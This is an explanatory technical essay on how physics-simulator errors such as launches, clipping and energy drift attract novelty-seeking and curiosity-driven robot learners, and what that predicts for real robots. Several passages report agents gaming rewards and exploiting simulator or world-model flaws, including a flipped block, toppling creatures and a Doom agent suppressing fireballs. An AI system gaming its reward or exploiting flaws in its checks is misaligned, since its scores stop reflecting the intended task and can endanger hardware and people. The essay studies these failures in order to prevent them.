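# Novelty-seeking agents, physics-simulator exploits and their consequences for real robots

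## Simulators, physical robots and the search for novelty

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how solid bodies move, collide and come to rest. Robotics researchers train robots in simulators before trying them on hardware, and some of their methods reward a robot for doing something new, whether or not the result is useful. These searches sometimes run into simulator errors, such as an object flying off at an impossible speed or a gripper sinking into the table. Such events score well because nothing like them has happened before. A physical robot has no simulator errors to find, but it can do other unusual things, such as hitting a table hard, falling over or breaking a finger. Whether a search that collects simulator errors would also produce rough behaviour on a real robot depends on how simulators fail and on what the search rewards.

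### Why robots train in simulation

A robot's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, shifting it towards actions that earn a higher numerical reward. Evolutionary algorithms keep many policies and make randomly altered copies of the ones that score best. Both methods need many trials, which are slow and expensive on hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists problems with hardware trials, including the cost of machines, the dependence on human helpers and the difficulty of repeating an experiment exactly. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel, and simulation played a key part in producing drone-racing policies that beat human champions.

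In simulation, a robot arm can push a small cube on a table millions of times. When the cube falls off the edge, the program puts it back. No one has to stand by, and a bad push damages nothing.

### What a physics engine computes

The physics engine is the part of a simulator that handles motion. It advances the simulated world in short steps, typically a few thousandths of a second each. *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into three stages: collision detection, contact resolution and time integration.

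Suppose the arm's fingertip is moving towards the cube. In collision detection, the engine looks for pairs of bodies that may be touching. For the fingertip and the cube, it calculates the points of contact, the direction perpendicular to the touching surfaces, and the gap between the two bodies, which is negative if they overlap. In contact resolution, it calculates the pushes that should keep the fingertip out of the cube, adds friction, and calculates both bodies' velocities after the contact. In time integration, it uses those velocities to move everything forward to the next step. The documentation of MuJoCo, an engine that many robotics laboratories use, summarizes the same loop as computing the accelerations at the present instant and then advancing the state by one time step.

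A physics engine computes nothing between time steps, so a fast fingertip can be above a cube at one step and inside it at the next. The engine must then correct an overlap that cannot occur in reality. Borse and colleagues identify contact resolution as the stage that most affects realism, stability and speed. They also note that several early engines, including PhysX and Bullet, came from games and animation, where motion mainly had to look plausible. Errors in handling contact or integrating motion can let one solid body enter or pass through another, which is known as clipping. They can also cause a launch, in which the engine corrects an overlap or contact error so abruptly that an object shoots away at unrealistic speed.

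### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens on the physical robot. Part of it comes from the contact errors just described, and part from more ordinary sources such as a wrong friction value, a joint that flexes or a battery whose voltage drops under load. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap of a particular policy π, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the policy's expected total reward in simulation or on the real robot. A policy that tolerates the differences can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is fairly crude.

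Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases", and that moving such a policy to hardware can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. Even a good simulator offers limited protection. They measure the mismatch in dynamics as an average over the states and actions of the real system, so it can be small even when the simulator is badly wrong about states the real robot seldom reaches. A search that tries millions of motions may well find those states.

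*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators that were neural networks trained to imitate recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They predicted unseen recordings accurately, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows of data contained a fall. Policies trained inside the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes of a physics test. Their imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the authors' own policy. These policies were rewarded for an ordinary walking task, not for novelty, yet training still led them to the region where the simulator erred in their favour.

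### Four ways of rewarding the unusual

Researchers have to measure a difference to reward it, but any two runs of the arm will differ in some joint angle. They therefore reduce each run to a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers they use to compare behaviours. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) have a simulated arm slide a mug across a table, and one of their descriptors is the mug's final x and y position. The same two numbers would work for the cube. They build other descriptors by pairing a quantity with a moment, such as the gripper's position when it first touches the object.

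If only the cube's final position counts, a slow push and a hard slap that leave it on the same spot are the same behaviour. Adding peak contact force as a third number makes them different behaviours, so a search for novelty can then reward harder slaps.

**Novelty search** selects behaviours that differ from those already found, without scoring success at a task. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced it with a simulated robot in a maze. The method keeps an archive of past behaviours and scores each new one by its distance from its nearest neighbours there and in the current population. Hitting a different wall scores well at first, but once the easy collisions run out, only robots that get further into the maze do. Novelty search solved the maze in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness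 to the goal. In the cube example, the archive would list the cube's past resting places, and a push would score highly if it left the cube far from all of them. Pushing the cube onto the floor would therefore score highly the first few times.

**Quality-diversity** methods collect many different behaviours and keep the best of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known of them, MAP-Elites, in full. The user picks the descriptor and a measure of performance, and the program divides the space of descriptors into cells. For the cube, the cells could be small squares on the table, and the measure of performance could be economy of motion. After a batch of random pushes, the program repeatedly picks a stored push, alters it slightly, simulates the result and looks up the square where the cube ended. It stores the new push if that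 square is empty, however poorly the push performs, or if the new push beats the one already there. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used this method to build a map of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation. The descriptor was the share of time that each leg spends on the ground. They then tried gaits from the map on the physical robot.

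Such searches need some constraints. Garrabé and colleagues start the gripper inside a 20 cm cube around the object, which is large enough to avoid many starting positions where the robot and object already overlap. They also forbid downward motion, to avoid physically unrealistic movements and unwanted collisions. They leave a thorough test on real hardware to future work.

An agent earns a **curiosity reward** for events that its own model predicts wrongly or with low confidence. In the arm's case, a neural network would predict where the cube will be after each action, and the reward would be the size of the error. Gentle pushes would earn less and less as the network learned to predict them. The arm would need no list of earlier resting places, since its memory of them would be in the network. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*,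 tested an influential version in video games, where an agent with no other reward got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

Rewarding an agent for raw prediction error has a known weakness with noise. An agent watching television static can never predict the next picture, so it keeps receiving the reward. Pathak and colleagues reduce the problem by predicting only features of the scene that are relevant to the agent's own actions. An older remedy, which *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, is to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. If a cube jumped at random under the arm's finger, the raw-error rule would keep rewarding the agent, but the reward under the improvement rule would fade once the network stopped getting better at predicting the cube.

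**Unsupervised skill discovery** means learning distinct behaviours without a task reward. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) give the policy a skill number at the start of each episode, and a second network, the discriminator, predicts that number from the states the robot visits. The policy gets more reward when its skill is easier to identify. With the cube, skill 1 might become "push it left" and skill 2 "push it to the far edge". The method also favours randomness within each skill, which makes the skills more distinct. On simulated bodies it produced running, hopping, flips, dives and falling over. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), the closest work to the cube example, a simulated arm learned to move an object in many directions without supervision. Earlier methods mostly needed researchers to restrict the discriminator's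 input to the object's coordinates.

The discriminator receives states but not actions, so it cannot detect some differences in behavior. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of an arm gripping a cup. If the cup does not move, an outside observer cannot tell how hard the arm is squeezing. This kind of search would neither encourage nor discourage a crushing grip unless the force affected the states.

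### Exploits, oddities and loopholes

Stories about unexpected robot behaviour in simulators tend to mix up three things. A physics exploit is a behaviour that works only because the simulator computes the physics wrongly. For example, an arm drives its fingertip into a cube, and the engine's correction throws the cube across the room. An odd but physically possible behaviour may look just as strange on screen, but a real arm could do it too, such as flicking the cube off the table with the back of its gripper. A reward loophole lets an agent collect reward without doing the intended task, and doesn't depend on faulty physics. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and received reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block over, which a real arm could also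 do to collect the same reward.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) sorts its anecdotes along similar lines, with separate headings for badly chosen scores, software bugs that evolution exploited and solutions that exceeded expectations. One loophole it describes comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved simulated creatures and scored them on average speed over the ground. Tall, rigid bodies evolved that simply toppled over. The simulator modelled the fall correctly, and the same fall would damage a real robot. So a behaviour that exploits no simulator bug can still be more worrying for hardware than one that does.

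*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats gaming a training signal and breaking the intended constraints of an environment as separate categories, but says they overlap somewhat. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) draws a sharper distinction. It defines a simulator as exploitable if policy A scores higher than policy B in the simulator but B scores higher in reality, under the same reward. Reward hacking is the same reversal between two reward functions, under the same physics. The paper proves that reversals between simulator and reality are essentially unavoidable once the set of possible policies is large. It also proves that any case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking, but not the other way round. These results assume a fixed reward, so they do not carry over directly to a novelty score, which changes as the archive fills.

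Novelty also complicates the sorting. If a researcher asks for cubes in new places, a cube on the far side of the room meets the request, and the only fault is in the simulated physics that put it there.

Simulator errors can also occur without a policy exploiting them. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited simulated benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare robot policies. In one episode, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket and the benchmark recorded a failure. On five such container tasks, 40 of that policy's 44 failures contained an error of this kind. These launches did not help the policy and usually made it fail the task. However, a score based on the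 can's distance from all its earlier resting places would have rewarded the same launch.

### From simulator errors to rough handling

Replaying the launched-cube motion on a physical arm would not launch the cube, because there is no physics engine to correct an overlap between the fingertip and the cube. The motors would still drive the fingertip down onto the solid cube. Replaying an exploit can therefore strain hardware even when the effect that earned the reward exists only in the simulator.

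It is harder to say what a novelty-driven agent would learn if it explored on the hardware itself. Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs matter beyond simulation because they stem from a designer's false assumptions, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. On that view, a method that readily finds launches in a simulator should readily find whatever its designer failed to rule out on a real table, including hard blows. But the possible outcomes differ. In a faulty physics engine, a slight overlap can throw the cube across the room, whereas a real arm has to supply all the energy itself. Many gentle pushes also leave the cube somewhere new.

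This matters in practice because researchers have begun to run these searches without a simulator. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents URSA, a quality-diversity method that discovers skills directly on physical robots and includes safety in its optimisation. To learn whether exploiting simulator errors predicts rough behaviour on real robots, one would want to know whether the methods that produce the most launches in simulation also cause the hardest impacts on hardware, and whether those impacts are harder than those of a robot that is only trying to complete a task.

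## How physics simulators produce launched objects, clipping and free energy

When a simulated cube flies off the table, the cause may be the length of the time step, the rule for correcting overlaps, the numerical method for updating the motion of bodies, or a simplified law of friction. Different settings control these errors, and a setting that fixes one can make another worse.

### Missing a collision between steps

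Suppose the arm flicks a 1 cm cube at 3 m/s towards an upright panel 2 cm thick, and the simulator takes 60 steps a second. The cube moves 5 cm per step but overlaps the panel along only 3 cm of its path (the panel's thickness plus the cube's width). On about two flicks in five, it is therefore in front of the panel at one step and behind it at the next. The engine detects no contact, so it computes no force between the cube and the panel. Programmers call this tunnelling. At 240 steps a second, the cube moves 1.25 cm per step and would have to exceed 7.2 m/s to tunnel.

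More often, a body ends the step partly inside another. For engines that prevent penetration by limiting velocities, Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, puts the overlap at about v × Δt, the approach speed times the step length. Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs the PhysX engine on graphics processors, uses 120 physics steps a second for its standard robot-hand task. A fingertip closing at 1 m/s could therefore sink up to 8 mm into a cube before the engine reacts.

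The engine then pushes the bodies apart, usually along the shortest vector that would separate the two shapes (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023, *Contact Models in Robotics*). If the cube's centre has already passed the middle of the panel, the shortest way out is through the far side, so the correction pushes the cube out that way instead of back the way it came. Contact geometry can also be wrong in other ways, especially near the sharp edges of meshes. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which was correct in every test.

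Some simulators avoid the problem by calculating the exact moment of each collision. Beker and colleagues note that these event-driven methods can be more accurate but usually require far more computation, so robotics mostly uses fixed time steps.

### Undoing an overlap

Suppose the program that resets the scene starts an episode with the cube 2 cm deep in the table. To remove the whole overlap in one step, the engine has to give the cube a speed equal to the overlap divided by the step length. With a step of 1/240 s, that is 0.02 × 240 = 4.8 m/s. If the cube keeps this speed after it is clear of the table, it rises v²/2g, or about 1.2 m, with energy that nothing in the simulated scene supplied.

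Engines usually correct more gently. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the Baumgarte correction, which adds an outward velocity proportional to the depth of the overlap. In general the speed is

v = βd/Δt,

where d is the depth and β the fraction of it that the engine removes per step. With β at 20%, the cube leaves at 0.96 m/s and rises about 5 cm. The height depends on the square of the speed, so a fifth of the correction gives a twenty-fifth of the height.

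The step length is in the denominator, so for a given overlap and a fixed β, shorter steps produce faster launches. At 1,000 steps a second, a full correction of 2 cm would throw the cube upwards at 20 m/s. But shorter steps also shrink the overlaps that come from ordinary motion. In a single clean collision, a cube arriving at speed v sinks in by at most v × Δt, so a full correction sends it back at no more than roughly v, as in a perfect bounce.

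The overlap behind a dramatic launch usually has another cause, such as a bad starting position or a motor strong enough to force a finger into an object. Garrabé and colleagues guard against bad starting positions by starting the gripper where it seldom overlaps the object.

Grasping can create overlaps because the solver, the routine that calculates contact forces, may stop before it finds forces that satisfy every contact. Many solvers repeatedly adjust the force at one contact at a time while holding the others fixed. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000 kg cube stacked on a 1 g cube, these solvers reached their iteration limit without finding a solution, which led to unrealistic motion. A robot hand holding a small object is a milder case because, as Abuelsamen points out, a grasp combines many simultaneous contacts with an object much lighter than the mechanism holding it.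 The fingers can sink a little further into the object at each step, and the accumulated overlap can give the object speed when it slips free.

### Energy from the arithmetic of motion

A simulator can create energy without any collision. The simplest way to advance a simulation, explicit Euler integration, uses the velocity and force at the start of a step as if they stayed constant until its end. Take a weight on a frictionless spring that oscillates at ω radians per second, with position x, velocity v and a step of h seconds:

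x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x

The energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). When the new values go into this formula, the cross terms cancel and leave

E_new = (1 + ω²h²)E.

The energy grows at every step, regardless of the weight's position or velocity. With ω = 20 rad/s and h = 0.01 s, each step multiplies the energy by 1.04. After 100 steps, or one simulated second, the energy is about fifty times its starting value and the weight swings seven times as far. Steps a tenth as long reduce the growth over the same second to a factor of about 1.5, but they require ten times as much computation.

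Semi-implicit Euler integration updates the velocity first and then moves the body with the new velocity. With this small change, the energy of the simulated spring fluctuates around a steady value as long as ωh stays below 2. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation calls this version "strictly better" than the explicit one, which MuJoCo does not offer.

Stiff contacts can exceed that limit. Suppose an engine treats the table as a spring of 10,000 N/m, and a 100 g cube overlaps it by 1 mm. The spring pushes with 10 N and stores 0.005 joules. If the engine applies that force for a whole 10 ms step, instead of reducing it as the cube rises, the cube reaches 1 m/s and has 0.05 joules of kinetic energy, ten times what the spring stored. The cube also moves 1 cm during the step, so it is clear of the table before the engine recalculates the force.

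MuJoCo's documentation describes further sources of free energy. Fast-spinning bodies with uneven mass can gain energy when the integrator handles gyroscopic forces explicitly. One example model simulates an ellipsoid rolling down a slope, which quickly diverges under the older Euler option but remains stable with the recommended integrator. Users can also add energy by accident when they set the coefficients in MuJoCo's joint damping formula, because a bad combination makes the "damping" push a joint in the direction it is already moving. MuJoCo does not check for this when it loads the model.

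Evolved virtual swimmers and vibrating soft robots have propelled themselves with energy from integration errors. Both had to keep moving in a way that produced these errors, whereas a single faulty time step can launch an object.

### Friction, soft contacts and pushes from nothing

Friction on a real table can act in any horizontal direction, up to a limit equal to the coefficient of friction times the force pressing the surfaces together. The allowed forces form a circle, which makes the equations hard to solve, so many engines replace the circle with a polygon, typically a square. In the version that Le Lidec and colleagues analyse, friction has a separate limit along each of two axes, so it can be 41% too strong along the diagonal. When they started a cube sliding in a straight line, it drifted sideways. This error won't launch objects, but it can move a pushed cube to places the same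 push would never move it on a real table.

MuJoCo relaxes a different condition, as does Drake, a simulator widely used for manipulation research. In reality, two hard bodies push on each other only while they touch. Under the relaxed rule, a sliding contact can keep pushing while the bodies separate at μ times the sliding speed. Beker and colleagues give the example of a box that rises off the table as something pushes it along. The force acts across a gap of about μ × sliding speed × time step. With μ = 0.5, the gap is 1 mm at 1 m/s with a 2 ms step, and 5 cm at 10 m/s with a 10 ms step.

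The energy is also wrong. In Le Lidec and colleagues' equations, the upward push adds as much power as friction removes, if one calculates both from the velocity at the end of the step. In their test, the sliding cube began to bounce, and its energy clearly differed from the exact solution.

MuJoCo's developers defend the relaxation by arguing that all real materials give a little, and that an object resting in a soft surface does rise slightly when something pushes it sideways. Le Lidec and colleagues answer that MuJoCo sets its softness to make the equations easier to solve, not to match any material, and they call it a "numerical trick". The developers' defence is reasonable for a rubber fingertip if someone has measured the rubber, but weaker for a hard cube on a hard table.

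In a soft contact, bodies sink into each other in proportion to the force between them, so a search that rewards hard squeezing will also find deep clipping. This type of contact cannot hold an object perfectly still by friction. Beker and colleagues describe a pen between two fingers that slides slowly downwards however hard the fingers press.

Designers sometimes have a simulator apply forces to bodies that are touching nothing. MuJoCo has a margin setting that starts contact forces before two surfaces meet, and a type of actuator for jets and propellers that pushes directly on a body. Simple robot models often use a similar shortcut, driving the robot's body directly instead of through wheels or legs. Unlike a real robot, the simulated one can then move without pushing against the ground. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited such a shortcut when they stood on a box, gripped it and travelled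 with it.

Video can mislead an observer about contact between simulated bodies. Abuelsamen notes that the shapes an engine uses for collisions often differ from the shapes it draws. Two bodies can therefore seem to intersect when their collision shapes only touch, or they can push on each other across a visible gap. The engine's contact data is more reliable than video for counting clips in a novelty search.

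### MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet compared

MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet involve different compromises. The table uses Beker and colleagues' classification, which they caution is only approximate because every engine has customized routines.

| Engine | How it treats contact | How it finds the forces | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Soft contact, with a single solution at each step | Newton's method by default, on all contacts together | Sinking under load, slow slipping in a grip, lift-off while sliding |
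| PhysX (Isaac) | Hard contact, with polygonal friction limits | Repeated sweeps through the contacts | Friction that depends on direction, overlap left when the sweeps stop early |
| Bullet | Hard contact, with polygonal friction limits | Repeated sweeps, or a slower exact method | As for PhysX |

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) used Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet to simulate 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table, starting each simulation from the same state as the real toss. They first tuned friction, stiffness and damping in each simulator for the best average fit to the recordings. The average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. The average orientation error was 16.5 degrees in Drake and Bullet and 21.7 degrees in MuJoCo.

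MuJoCo's impacts were softer than the real ones. They lasted longer, had lower peak forces than those in the other simulators, and let the cube sink further into the table. So a robot in MuJoCo may hit a table hard while its contact sensor registers only a moderate force. In Drake and Bullet, the cube bounced too little, and sometimes it slid where the real one bounced and landed on another face.

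The best-fit friction coefficients also differed, at 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, while Acosta and colleagues had measured 0.18. The tuning presumably corrected in part for errors elsewhere in the contact model, and it might not do so for a different motion.

Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. Both simulators reproduced the overall motion well over the 50 ms around each impact. They conclude that modern simulators can capture dynamic impacts with friction. This is encouraging for ordinary tosses and landings, but they did not test the deep overlaps and extreme speeds that produce launches.

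There is less evidence on PhysX. Acosta and colleagues tried Isaac Gym and found its accuracy on the cube "quite poor", but at the time users could not adjust the softness of its contacts. *ROS-PyBullet Interface* (2022) summarizes earlier comparisons in which PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet, matched real manipulation better than MuJoCo did. In another comparison, PhysX did better than Bullet on assemblies of simple objects but worse on complex ones.

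Readers can no longer identify the physics engine from the simulator's name alone. Abuelsamen notes that an experiment in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, may use PhysX or a GPU version of MuJoCo, and that the two engines make different contact errors.

### What the settings fix and what they cost

Smaller time steps reduce tunnelling and integration error. MuJoCo's documentation describes the time step as perhaps the most important parameter a user can adjust. Halving it roughly doubles the computation, which matters to anyone running thousands of simulated robots at once. Acosta and colleagues used 1,480 steps a second and found that a higher rate improved none of their simulators. Smaller steps also can't correct a wrong contact direction or a cube that starts inside the table.

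**Damping** takes energy out of the simulation. One way to use it is to correct overlaps with a damped spring, as Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes for Genesis, a simulator that follows MuJoCo's conventions. The correction has the form

a = −bφ′ − kφ,

where φ is the overlap, φ′ its rate of change, and b and k depend on a chosen recovery time. If that time is 20 ms, a cube 2 cm deep speeds up to about 0.4 m/s while it is still inside the table, then slows and settles at the surface without a launch. Making the time step shorter doesn't make the correction more violent, because the recovery time stays the same. In exchange, the overlap lasts for many steps. A much shorter recovery time would clear it sooner, but it could throw the cube, since the table cannot pull it back down, and it would make the equations harder to solve accurately.

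Damping in the simulated robot's joints suppresses vibration, but if the real joints have less damping, the policy learns to control a robot more sluggish than the real one. MuJoCo's fix for spinning bodies causes a smaller error of the same kind because it slightly slows any tumbling object.

PhysX lets the user cap the speed at which it pushes overlapping bodies apart. With a cap of 1 m/s, no single correction can lift the cube more than about 5 cm, however deep the overlap was. But clearing a 2 cm overlap then takes 20 ms, and fingers that close faster than the cap can keep sinking in. Capping the speed of every body is cruder. To rule out tunnelling through a 2 cm panel at 60 steps a second, even for a very small object, the cap would have to be 1.2 m/s, a speed that a dropped object reaches after falling 7 cm.

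PhysX and Bullet can also check the whole path of a fast-moving body for collisions, not just its position at each step. This prevents most tunnelling but slows the simulation somewhat, and it doesn't help when bodies already overlap.

Researchers could discourage clipping through the reward instead. Abuelsamen found that NVIDIA's benchmark code measures how deeply objects overlap in its assembly tasks and reduces the reward as the depth approaches a millimetre. But of 21 methods for turning an object in a robot hand, none penalized overlap in the training reward, so only the contact settings limited how deeply the policies could clip.

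### Exploits of learned simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, uses a neural network instead of contact equations. Unless someone builds physical laws into the network, its predictions may not conserve energy or keep an object in one place.

The best-known early exploit comes from *World Models*, in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a network that imitated a level of the video game Doom. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. It found ways of moving that stopped the network from producing fireballs or made them fade as they formed. When the network's predictions were least random, the agent averaged 2,086 inside the network but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent acting at random.

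Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the network's predictions more random, so that no trick worked reliably. At the best setting, the average score inside the network fell to 918, but the score in the real game rose to 1,092. With still more randomness, the real score fell again because the network's version of the game became too hard to learn from.

Robot policies have since found similar exploits. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on video and motor commands from a G1 humanoid robot tasked with lifting a box by its handle. One policy moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. Another kept the hand well away from the box and drew it closer by what they call an "invisible force". A conventional physics engine would need a large contact error to produce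 either event, but the world model only had to predict the wrong image.

The researchers then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model on the recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot. Amigo and colleagues report no damage from running the exploits, but their policy could move each joint target by at most 0.02 radians per command, ten times a second. This limit of about 11 degrees a second made a violent blow unlikely. The same procedure would be riskier with a fast, unrestricted arm.

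Exploits can be subtler than a teleporting box. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that several policies partly collapsed into actions that were poor or senseless in reality but earned high reward in the model. Small errors in depth, contact or the robot's response were enough to change which attempts counted as successes. The paper recommends stopping training when results on the real robot stop improving, or keeping the policy close to the one it started from. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead gives less weight to stretches of imagined motion that the model has badly hallucinated. This depends on detecting the hallucinations, and a model's predictions can be wrong without showing any uncertainty. Amigo and colleagues also tested a smaller world model whose predictions varied far too little for the size of its errors. Policies trained entirely inside it failed every attempt on the real robots.

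*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the conditions that rule out reward hacking in a small, finite set of policies have no equivalent for errors in the world model. The paper does derive a safe horizon, which is a number of steps within which a weaker form of exploitation cannot occur. Short imagined episodes are therefore safer than long ones, but they can't teach a robot a task that takes longer than the horizon.

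## Why novelty scores rise at simulator errors, and what that predicts for hardware

The usual novelty scores measure how much a result differs from what the agent has already done, or from what its model predicts. A cube launched by a simulator error differs greatly from both, and the scores include no check on whether the result obeys the laws of physics. How high the score goes and how long it stays high depend on the formula.

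### Distance to stored behaviours

In novelty search, Lehman and Stanley score a behaviour x by its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours among the stored behaviours and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. The researcher chooses k by experiment. Any behaviour that scores above a set minimum joins the archive permanently.

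Suppose the descriptor is the cube's final position and k is 10. After several thousand pushes, the stored positions cover the table so densely that an ordinary push leaves the cube an average of 2 cm from its ten nearest neighbours and scores 0.02 m. Then the fingertip forces the cube into the table, the engine throws it out, and it comes to rest on the floor, 1.5 m from the nearest stored position. All ten neighbours are at least that far away, so the launch scores at least 1.5 m, 75 times as much as the push. The search will now try many variations on the launch.

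One stored launch hardly lowers the score of the next. If a second launch lands 10 cm from the first, it has one close neighbour and nine that are still about 1.5 m away, so it scores (0.1 + 9 × 1.5)/10, or 1.36 m. The score drops to about 10 cm only once the archive holds ten launches near that spot. With a larger k, more launches must accumulate there before the score drops that far, so the search favours the spot for longer.

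Some descriptors give the launch no novelty advantage. If the program ignores results off the table, the launch scores nothing. If it records the last position on the table, the launch scores about the same as a push to the edge.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is practical because the task limits what a robot can do. A robot in a maze, for example, has only so many places to stop. A launch bug loosens that limit. The floor of a 5 m square room has 25 times the area of a 1 m square table, so the archive needs about 25 times as many entries to cover the floor as densely. In a simulated world without walls, the search may never run out of new resting places.

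MAP-Elites fills empty cells regardless of distance, so a cube 1.5 m from the table fills one cell, just like a cube 5 cm past the last stored push. If the grid of cells stops at the edge of the table, a cube on the floor gains nothing. However, MAP-Elites keeps the best performer in each cell, which can favour a bug. If performance is measured by economy of motion, a small press that launches the cube into the far corner of the table beats an ordinary push all the way across.

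### Prediction error

A curiosity reward often measures surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened. Burda, Edwards and colleagues used this reward in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), which trained agents in 54 simulated environments without any task reward. For a cube whose speed the model predicts with a bell curve of mean μ and spread σ, an observed speed v gives a surprise of

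−log p(v) = (v − μ)²/(2σ²) + log(σ√(2π)).

If the spread is fixed, the second term is the same for every push, and the reward amounts to the squared error.

Suppose the model predicts a speed of 0.1 m/s with a spread of 0.05 m/s. An ordinary push that moves the cube at 0.15 m/s is one spread away from the prediction, so the first term is 0.5. A cube that the engine ejects from the table at 4.8 m/s, as in the earlier example of a 2 cm overlap, is 94 spreads away, so the first term is 94²/2, or 4,418. That is almost 9,000 times as much, compared with a 75-fold ratio for distance, mostly because the error is squared. Under Schmidhuber's original curiosity reward, which *Curiosity-Critic* gives as the plain distance between the predicted and actual outcomes, the ratio would be 94.

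With the squared version, if a certain press launches the cube only once in a thousand tries, the launches still add an average of 4.4 to the reward for each try, about nine times the reward for an ordinary push. A distance score would rise by only 0.0015 m on average. But novelty search stores individual runs instead of averaging them, so it keeps the one run that launched the cube.

Routine engineering can shrink these numbers. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) rescales each input to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then clips it to between −5 and 5. If the cube's speed had a mean of 0.1 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, any speed above 0.35 m/s would count as 0.35 m/s. The first term could then be at most 12.5, so a launch would still score 25 times as high as an ordinary push, but no higher than a brisk slap.

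### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five networks to predict the next state, each on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

r = mean over the networks of ‖f(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²,

where x is the current state, a the action, f(x, a) one network's prediction and f̄(x, a) the average prediction. The formula does not contain the actual next state. If all five networks expect about 0.1 m/s and differ by only 0.01 m/s, the reward is about 0.0001, whether the cube then creeps forward or hits the ceiling.

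The launch affects the reward only once it is in the training data. Sampling with replacement leaves any given event out of about 37% of samples, so typically three of the five networks train on the launch. If those three predicted 4.8 m/s while the other two still predicted 0.1 m/s, the variance would be 5.3, tens of thousands of times its previous value. The agent would then have a strong incentive to repeat the press. After more launches, all five networks would have examples to learn from and the reward would fall.

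Disagreement among the networks can also draw an agent towards a bug before the first launch, if the bug lies in a region they have not yet been trained on. Deep overlaps and extreme speeds are such regions, because ordinary pushes seldom produce them.

### When the attraction fades

A bug that gives the same result every time soon becomes familiar to the agent, but one with random results can keep a curiosity reward high indefinitely, depending on how the reward is calculated. The table compares two presses after many tries. The first always launches the cube at 4.8 m/s to the same spot. The second launches it on half the tries, landing it in different spots on the floor, and moves it at 0.1 m/s on the other half.

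| Score | Ordinary push | First launch | Launch every time, after many tries | Launch half the time, after many tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to stored positions (m) | 0.02 | 1.5 | Near 0 | Falls as the floor fills up |
| Squared prediction error (m²/s²) | 0.0025 | 22 | Near 0 | 5.5 |
| Disagreement (m²/s²) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

In the last column, the best single prediction is the average speed, 2.45 m/s, which is wrong by 2.35 m/s on every try. More data won't reduce this error, but the five networks all converge to the same average, so their disagreement disappears.

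The network could instead learn that the result varies and widen its bell curve to a spread of 2.35 m/s. The surprise would then average 2.3, against −1.6 for an ordinary push. The gap is much smaller than 4,418, but the launch still gets a higher reward. Burda and colleagues also note in the large-scale study that even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the randomness of the outcome, so the agent seeks out the most random outcomes.

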